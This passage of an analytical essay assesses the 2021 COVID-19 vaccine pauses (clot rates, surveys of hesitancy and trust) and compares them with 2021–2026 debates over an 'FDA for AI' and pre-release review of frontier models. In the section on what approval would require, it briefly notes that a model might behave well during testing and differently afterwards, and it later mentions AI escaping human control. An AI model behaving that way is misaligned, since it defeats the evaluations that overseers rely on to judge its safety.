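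Among people vaccinated after the pause, the rate of the clotting disorder fell to about 2 per million. The warning may have contributed by leading young women to choose other vaccines, which would count in favour of the pause. But some of the later doses were boosters, and doctors may have reported fewer cases once the publicity faded, so the fall may have had other causes.

The risk was also less concentrated than it had looked in April, when all 15 confirmed patients were women. Of the eventual 60 patients, a third were men and fewer than half were women under 50, which supports the ACIP members who said they did not yet know who was at risk. A halt confined to young women would still have been the better choice, even though it would have left many of the eventual patients unprotected. About 15% of patients died, so the rate for women aged 50 to 64 implies 0.6 clot deaths per million doses,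 far fewer than the COVID-19 deaths that the CDC expected those doses to prevent.

The medical case for the pause looks weaker in hindsight. Officials had wanted time to teach doctors to recognise TTS and avoid heparin, but Farizo and colleagues report that the proportion of patients who died did not fall after the pause. None of those who died had received intravenous heparin, and half died within about a day of reaching hospital. Only eight patients had died by August 2021, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. The danger from heparin was also less certain than officials feared, because Greinacher and colleagues had found in the laboratory that high concentrations inhibited platelet activation.

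Regulators restricted the vaccine once alternatives were plentiful. On 16 December 2021 ACIP voted unanimously to prefer the mRNA vaccines. On 5 May 2022 the FDA limited the Johnson & Johnson vaccine to adults who could not get another vaccine for medical or practical reasons and those who would otherwise refuse vaccination. It cited the severity of TTS, which could kill quickly even with prompt treatment, and the wide availability of mRNA vaccines that did not carry the risk. The FDA still judged that the benefits outweighed the risks for people who would otherwise go unvaccinated, a group that the April 2021 pause had also covered.

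Both vaccines were eventually withdrawn at their makers' request, officially for reasons other than safety. The US authorisation for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine ended on 1 June 2023. FDA's *Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine* lists the company's reasons: the government's last lots had expired, there was no demand for new ones, and the company did not plan to update the vaccine for new variants. The EU authorisation for AstraZeneca's vaccine ended on 27 March 2024 for commercial reasons, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Vaxzevria* (2024). Safety concerns had nevertheless reduced demand in the United States. Farizo and colleagues think the official preference for mRNA vaccines was probably a major reason why use fell from 3 million doses in the last four months of 2021 to about 1 million in the next four.

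### Demand for the halted vaccines

The 2021 debate conflated three things that a pause might damage: demand for the paused vaccine, demand for any COVID-19 vaccine, and trust in the authorities. The damage was clearest in demand for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Americans received about 6 million doses of it between the end of the pause and 31 August 2021. That was about 47,000 a day, less than a third of the earlier pace, whereas the CDC model reported by MacNeil and colleagues had assumed half the earlier pace. The pause was not the only cause, because the overall supply of vaccines by then exceeded demand.

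Surveys suggest that the pause made people more wary of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, surveyed two groups of unvaccinated adults between 19 and 23 April 2021. The first group (271 people) included only those who were neutral or negative about COVID-19 vaccines, while the second (286 people) was open to any unvaccinated adult. After reading the CDC's web page about the pause, 47% of the first group and 49% of the second said it had reduced their confidence in the vaccine's safety. The page mentioned only "a small number of reports". Asked to guess the number, which was six, 69% of the first group and 47% of the second said 100 or more. Both groups were paid volunteers from an online panel, most of them under 50, so the percentages do not represent the country as a whole.

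Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022) found almost the same reaction in a much larger sample. For *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, they ran two surveys from 30 March to 13 May 2021 among internet users who had landed on dead web addresses. In the second survey, 48% of unvaccinated respondents said that information about the pause made them less willing to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. But only 5 to 7% of the people invited took part, and they may differ from those who declined.

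European results are mixed. In *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions*, de Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022) surveyed Dutch people shortly before the suspension and again after vaccinations resumed, collecting 2,628 responses. On a five-point scale, respondents were 0.7 points less willing to take AstraZeneca's vaccine than COVID-19 vaccines in general. Because this figure compares vaccines rather than measuring change over time, some of the gap may have existed before the suspension.

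In Italy, Deiana and colleagues found that the suspension of AstraZeneca's vaccine shifted people to Pfizer's, particularly in regions with more Google searches about side effects. Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023) summarise this work in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* and caution that the local supply of alternatives can affect such results. Such a shift leads to few additional deaths if there is enough Pfizer vaccine for everyone, but otherwise some people wait longer to be vaccinated.

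### Willingness to take any COVID-19 vaccine

The critics' larger fear was that people would lose faith in all the vaccines. Salmon and colleagues measured this by the proportion of unvaccinated people who planned to wait or refuse. Among 56,193 unvaccinated respondents, that proportion rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause, by 0.4 points a day during it, and not at all afterwards. There is therefore no sign that the pause made hesitancy rise faster.

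Much of the rise is probably an artefact, because as willing people get vaccinated, those who remain unvaccinated are more hesitant on average, even if nobody changes their mind. Counting hesitant people as a share of all respondents, vaccinated or not, largely removes this problem. On the survey's figures, that share was about 42% before the pause, 43% during it and 40% afterwards, so hesitancy changed little overall. Among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, however, hesitancy had been falling before the pause and rose during it, as the critics predicted, and then levelled off.

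The two American surveys gave different results on how far doubts spread to the mRNA vaccines. In the survey by Salmon and colleagues, 43% of unvaccinated people said the pause made them less willing to get an mRNA vaccine. About three-quarters of Mishra and Dexter's respondents reported no change in their intention to get one. The wording may explain part of the difference. Mishra and Dexter used a counterfactual question, which they consider less likely to exaggerate changes of mind than asking people directly whether the news had changed their view. They also cite a study by Hsieh and colleagues, which found that overall hesitancy in the United States remained stable after the pause.

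Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared changes in vaccine uptake over 15 weeks in 19 European countries that suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine and nine that did not. In the countries that suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine, first doses of any vaccine were 0.5 percentage points lower and first doses of AstraZeneca's were 0.6 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

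This result is only weakly reassuring. The reported p-value of 0.86 implies that the true effect on first doses of any vaccine could plausibly range from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 5. The comparison also leaves out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine. People in the nine other countries heard the news too, and if it put them off, comparing the two groups would hide the damage. There is evidence that this happened. Carrieri and colleagues describe a study by Petersen and colleagues that tracked eight Western countries daily and found that hesitancy rose partly in response to suspensions elsewhere.

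Carrieri and colleagues compared weeks instead of countries, using interviews with more than 35,000 people across the EU. Hesitancy was 4 percentage points higher in the week after the suspensions than in the week before, but most of the increase soon disappeared. People with high trust in science hardly reacted, and hesitancy rose by over 8 points more among everyone else than among them. The study had no comparison group of countries that the news hadn't reached, so it cannot separate the effect of the suspensions from the effect of the clots themselves.

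*Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) found a much larger swing. It used an online survey of 696 people in and around Luxembourg to compare those who answered just before the EMA's press conference of 18 March with those who answered just after. The estimated proportion willing to be vaccinated rose from 34% to 83%. The main estimate rests on only about 130 people who answered near that moment, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 14 to 93 percentage points. Most suspending governments also resumed vaccination within hours, so the study cannot separate the effect of the EMA's words from the effect of that decision. The result suggests that the damage was quickly reversible, but the size of the increase is hard to believe given the 4 points found across the EU.

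Together, these studies rule out a lasting collapse in willingness to be vaccinated, but they cannot rule out Mowshowitz's forecast of thousands of deaths. For 2,000 deaths to follow, 4 million people would have had to stay unvaccinated. That is only about 1.5% of American adults, too small a share for surveys like these to detect reliably. Internet surveys also reach few of the homeless, homebound and imprisoned people who stood to lose most when the single-dose vaccine was unavailable.

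### Trust in the authorities

Defenders had hoped that a visible investigation would strengthen trust, and for some people it did. When Salmon and colleagues gave respondents a short description of the safety problem, 34% said it increased their trust in vaccine safety monitoring, 40% reported no effect, and the remaining quarter or so trusted it less. The answers depended heavily on what people already thought of the CDC:

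| Effect on trust in safety monitoring | People who trusted the CDC | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| More trust | 47% | 19% |
| Less trust | 13% | 52% |

The pause therefore reassured mainly people who already trusted the authorities. It did little to reassure the distrustful people Gounder had wanted to win back, many of whom took it as further grounds for suspicion. The question may also have made responses to the pause more favorable, because respondents had just read a brief, calm summary instead of the headlines. In the Dutch surveys, which measured trust before and after the suspension, de Vries and colleagues found that trust in the vaccination campaign fell slightly, by 0.2 points on the five-point scale, while general willingness to be vaccinated did not change.

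Openness about the risk also depended on clinics telling patients about it. In a follow-up survey by Salmon and colleagues, 17.5% of the 1,845 people who said they had received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after the pause reported getting no information about the risk of TTS. Some may have forgotten a leaflet or a conversation. Even so, Sandman's informed-consent alternative would have relied on the same clinics to deliver the warning, without a national halt to draw attention to it.

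## How the pauses entered arguments about AI, 2021 to 2026

The US pause was still in force when Axios' *Tech shows that side effects aren't just for vaccines* compared it with the regulation of AI. On 21 April 2021 the EU had published draft rules that would restrict some uses of AI, including real-time facial recognition and social credit scoring. Axios pointed out that such rules came late. Scientists designed the first mRNA vaccines in days but spent nearly a year testing them, and regulators halted a vaccine already in use after a handful of clots. Most technology companies, by contrast, had put their products into daily life before any regulator looked at them. That week federal investigators were examining a fatal crash in Texas of a Tesla with nobody behind the wheel, but they had not halted the company's driver-assistance system.

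Axios asked what would happen if society handled every innovation as carefully as vaccines. The world might be safer, but it would lose benefits nobody could have foreseen. If social media had needed prior ethical review, Darnella Frazier might never have been able to post her video of George Floyd's killing, and a jury might never have convicted Derek Chauvin.

Regulators can refuse to let a medicine onto the market, or they can stop the use of one that people already use. The comparison combines these two powers. The vaccine halts used the second, while most later arguments about AI concern the first.

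### The 2022 argument over government competence

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, estimated a more than 90% chance that advanced AI would bring ruin within a lifetime. He thought humanity would survive only if many things went right, including technical research, conduct inside AI companies and coordination between countries. He accepted that success in one area would make success in the others more likely, because all of them depend on general competence. But he took COVID-19 as evidence that governments had little of it. The US government, he wrote, had banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment bought by states and warned citizens not to use such equipment.

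Soares did not mention the vaccine pauses, but his readers soon brought them up. One cited Mowshowitz's posts as proof that much better COVID policy had been possible. Another had stopped trusting those posts after sharing one and being embarrassed when better-informed people criticised it. This reader pointed out that Mowshowitz had ridiculed the European suspensions because he did not believe the clots were real, whereas Denmark's calculations had favoured using other vaccines. A defender replied that Mowshowitz had made no real error, since he had also argued that the vaccine would be worth taking even if every clot were real. The defender added that such details mattered little compared with larger failures, such as the slowness to run trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

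The sceptical reader was right about the clots but only partly right about Denmark, which made its calculation about a month after suspending the vaccine. The defender's fallback argument does not hold for young women, because their risks and benefits were close.

Soares's inference from COVID to AI assumes that officials made bad decisions given what they knew at the time, that these decisions were typical of their record, and that competence carries over from health agencies to whoever would handle AI. One commenter doubted the last assumption, noting that China's nuclear weapons programme came through the Cultural Revolution almost untouched while purges wrecked much of the rest of the state. The vaccine halts were errors of too much caution, whereas Soares feared too little, so they support his forecast only if the same weakness causes both kinds of error.

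The case against Mowshowitz is also incomplete, because a wrong post about clots is a reason to check his other judgements but does not show that governments did well. His defenders cannot dismiss a vaccine suspension as too minor to count against him and still use it as evidence that governments will mishandle AI.

### An "FDA for AI"

The comparison with drug regulation became an active political question in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software. Anthropic shared it with just over 40 organisations so they could repair their systems first. Posner's *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs* used the announcement to argue for government regulation of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

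On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the White House's top economic adviser, said officials were considering an order under which new AI models would be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Opponents responded with the "invisible graveyard" argument, that slow approval causes deaths that go largely unnoticed. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) says the FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol three years after it was available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. It cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year, and argues that officials escape blame for such deaths. Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* makes the same argument, citing recent refusals to approve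 drugs for melanoma and Huntington's disease.

These pieces share the 2021 critics' theory of blame, but their examples are drugs that the FDA withheld and its slow approval of COVID tests. Those examples suit an argument against approval before release better than the vaccine halts do. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also contrasts the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays current. This comparison is less apt, because the drug figure runs from discovery to registration and so includes years of laboratory work and trials as well as the regulator's review.

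The proposed order was much weaker than Hassett's comparison implied. Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026) reports that the draft gave the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch, but only if companies agreed, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump still postponed the signing on 21 May because the order "could have been a blocker". He signed a nearly identical text on 2 June, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The final version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), kept the clause against licensing but cut the access period to at most 30 days before a company shares a model with other trusted partners. In July the departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan repeated that there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's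 *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

Practice soon diverged from the text. According to *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), when Anthropic decided to widen access to Mythos and another model, Claude Fable, the White House invoked export controls to keep foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the rule too complex to enforce and shut the models down for everyone. Fable returned weeks later with new guardrails.

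This shutdown resembles the vaccine pause far more closely than any licensing scheme does. In both cases the government stopped a product over a suspected danger and later let it return with added safeguards. But the health agencies published their case count and the number of doses on the first day, and their advisers debated the evidence in recorded meetings. Londoño complains that nobody outside the talks knew what had made Fable too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. Silver and Mowshowitz could use the government's own numbers to argue against the vaccine pause, while critics of the Fable shutdown had no such numbers.

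Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposes most technology regulation, made a similar point with a parable in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Leviathan Waking* (2026). He imagined a country with a large drug industry and no FDA, whose officials boast that they do not license drugs. One company develops a cancer cure that is lethal at a slightly higher dose. The government offers a voluntary safety check, but the company takes "voluntary" literally and releases the drug without it. An informal system like this can restrict companies as much as licensing does while giving them less warning.

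Some people still supported formal approval after the order. In October Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an FDA-style system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* described growing interest instead in a body like FINRA, the industry-run organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, preferred independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control.

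### What approval would require

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard scholar of the FDA, and Carson Ezell had already examined how far the drug model fits AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as the power to make a firm test its product, combined with the power to decide from the results whether the firm may proceed. Each power strengthens the other, because companies follow the regulator's testing standards when they cannot sell without its consent.

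The system works for drugs partly because a molecule stays the same. Regulators can pool data from thousands of patients who took it, as the CDC could compare six cases with 6.8 million doses of one vaccine. An AI model changes when someone trains it further or connects it to other software, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Drug regulators also know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have established ways to measure them. Companies that test AI models for dangerous behaviour can look only for the kinds they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

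Approval at the point of sale could also come too late for AI. A failed drug usually harms nobody, but thieves could steal an AI model that its developer never released. A regulator might therefore need authority over training itself. That would be hard to enforce, although the largest training runs use so much computing power that authorities could probably detect them. Even the FDA struggles to make companies keep their promises. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research.

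They suggest that better tests and institutions might solve these problems, and they take no position on whether the benefits of drug approval outweigh its drawbacks. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the technology industry, likewise looked to the FDA for lessons and rejected the question of whether AI needs its own FDA as too crude. Neither work answers the invisible graveyard argument, which is about whether a regulator with a veto will use it too often.

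### Mowshowitz on AI rules

Mowshowitz wanted the FDA to intervene less in 2021 but has since supported government control over the release of the most powerful AI models. He explained the difference in 2023 by imagining a single dial that set how freely people could build, invent and do business. He would turn it up from any realistic setting, even allowing for the danger from AI. But he would prefer separate dials, so that society could build more houses and solar panels while restraining a few activities, such as research that makes viruses more dangerous.

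He used COVID as an example. If there were strong evidence of a 50% chance that the virus would mutate into a threat to human survival unless the world suppressed it, he argued, slightly stricter versions of ordinary restrictions would barely help. Only bold research combined with real suppression would help much. He considered general caution a poor substitute for a measure aimed at the particular danger.

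In May 2026, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, he applied this to Mythos. He thought a formal review before release would be good, and eventually necessary, if it covered only the leading companies' largest models and its procedures were hard to abuse. He also accepted that every familiar objection still held. Review would slow the spread of benefits, favour well-connected companies and give foreigners a reason to avoid American models. He feared the improvised version, in which the White House decides case by case.

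His positions are consistent, because he weighs the size of the danger each time. He dismissed the clots as too few to matter and thinks advanced AI might kill everyone. But he can still misjudge a danger, as he did with the clots. He also argues that when a danger grows exponentially, people can only act too early or too late. A defender of the vaccine halts could have said the same about the surge in British clot reports, but that surge had a natural limit because it came mostly from doctors recognising and reporting a risk that had existed from the start.

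### How far the analogy holds

The vaccine dispute could be settled, at least roughly, because people could count the harms. Within days of the pause, Brookings' *The Johnson and Johnson vaccine pause and the challenge of risk assessment* compared the clots with road accidents, which kill about 12 in 100,000 Americans a year, more than 900 times the known risk of dying from a vaccine clot. The later US death count reduces that ratio to about 250, but an error of that size made little difference to the decision for older people. The clot risk would have had to be about 80 times the one known on 23 April for the pause to prevent as much harm as it caused among average unvaccinated people.

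Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI have no such anchor. Soares put it above 90%, while the technology writer Ben Lorica describes his own estimate as on the low side in Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. A simple calculation shows why the disagreement matters. Suppose that delaying a new model by a month would cost 10,000 lives through slower medical progress, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay would save lives on average if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than this:

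10,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 800,000

Nobody can measure such a small change in risk. Someone who believes that a month of testing lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000 will find the delay obviously worthwhile, but someone who believes that the tests would miss the danger, or that a less careful rival would use the month to catch up, will see only the drawbacks. Carpenter and Ezell warn against using an imagined end of the world to justify the strictest available rule. The calculation supports them, because a measure's value depends on how much it reduces the risk, however terrible the outcome. Some AI risks are easier to assess than a tendency to escape human control, such as models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, for which the June order sets up classified tests.

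The possible harms from AI are also harder to contain than those from the vaccine. A clot could kill the person vaccinated, but it could not spread, and new cases would stop within weeks of the last injection. An AI system could help many attackers at once, and a company cannot recall a model once thieves or the public have copied it. Tufekci favoured caution about this sort of tail risk, though in 2021 she thought the pause itself was the irreversible step.

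Some AI delays do less harm than critics suggest because people have substitutes. Americans who could not get the Johnson & Johnson vaccine often had an mRNA vaccine nearby, and people waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the old one, so they lose only the improvement while the delay lasts. A 30-day review would take up 7 to 10% of the 10 to 15 months that a model stays current. The improvement may still matter a great deal to people defending computer systems. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, predicted in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, according to Görgen. If he is right, holding back an American model could leave defenders without the best tool just as attackers acquire a similar one, a kind of rivalry that the vaccine halts did not involve.

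Halts are easy to lift in both fields, but their effects can persist. Clinics could resume injections in a day, yet demand for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine never recovered. Anthropic could switch Fable back on, but businesses that depended on it had learned that the government might remove it without notice. Caution before release makes sense when the danger is grave and a test could plausibly reveal it, because a model delayed by mistake can still come out later, while one released by mistake may be impossible to withdraw. This reasoning gives much less support to stopping a model already in wide use over a risk that officials will not describe. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* quotes critics of the Fable shutdown who called it a restraint on expression "justified by speculative risk".

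### Small incidents and unseen catastrophes

Critics of the FDA use the bias towards visible harms to argue for fewer restrictions, but the same bias can also lead to too few. An official who responds mainly to identifiable victims may overreact to a single crash or a chatbot scandal, yet neglect a catastrophe that has not happened, because its victims cannot be identified, like the patients who die while a treatment is delayed. Carpenter and Ezell describe a related error, the belief that the worst harm on record is the worst that can occur.

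Whether regulators are more likely to be too cautious or too lax depends partly on whether they must approve a product before its release. The FDA had authorised the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, so its officials would have had to answer for every further clot. No agency had approved Tesla's driver-assistance system in advance, and the Texas crash led to an investigation but not a halt. An agency that approved AI models would probably become more cautious for the same reason the FDA did. Without such an agency, officials have less to fear from a dangerous release because they never permitted it.

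People who lose from delay also get heard more easily in AI than in medicine. Görgen reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks each spoke to Trump in the hours before he postponed the May order. Although the order was voluntary, Trump worried that it would make the United States lose its lead over China, so the harm visible to him was slower progress.

Some people expect a smaller AI disaster to alert governments before a larger one. After the response to COVID, Soares called this wishful thinking, and one of his readers thought only an event killing a tenth or more of working-age people would be enough. The vaccine halts suggest that governments can react quickly to a warning and still choose the wrong target. Officials stopped injections for men of 70 because of six clots in younger women. After an AI accident, they might similarly halt the model in the news and ignore a more dangerous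 one still inside a laboratory. One proposal that Lorica finds more practical, at least in principle, would require companies to evaluate their internal models before using them to build successors. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. Whoever decided would have to rely on test results alone, before the public had seen the model or any harm from it.
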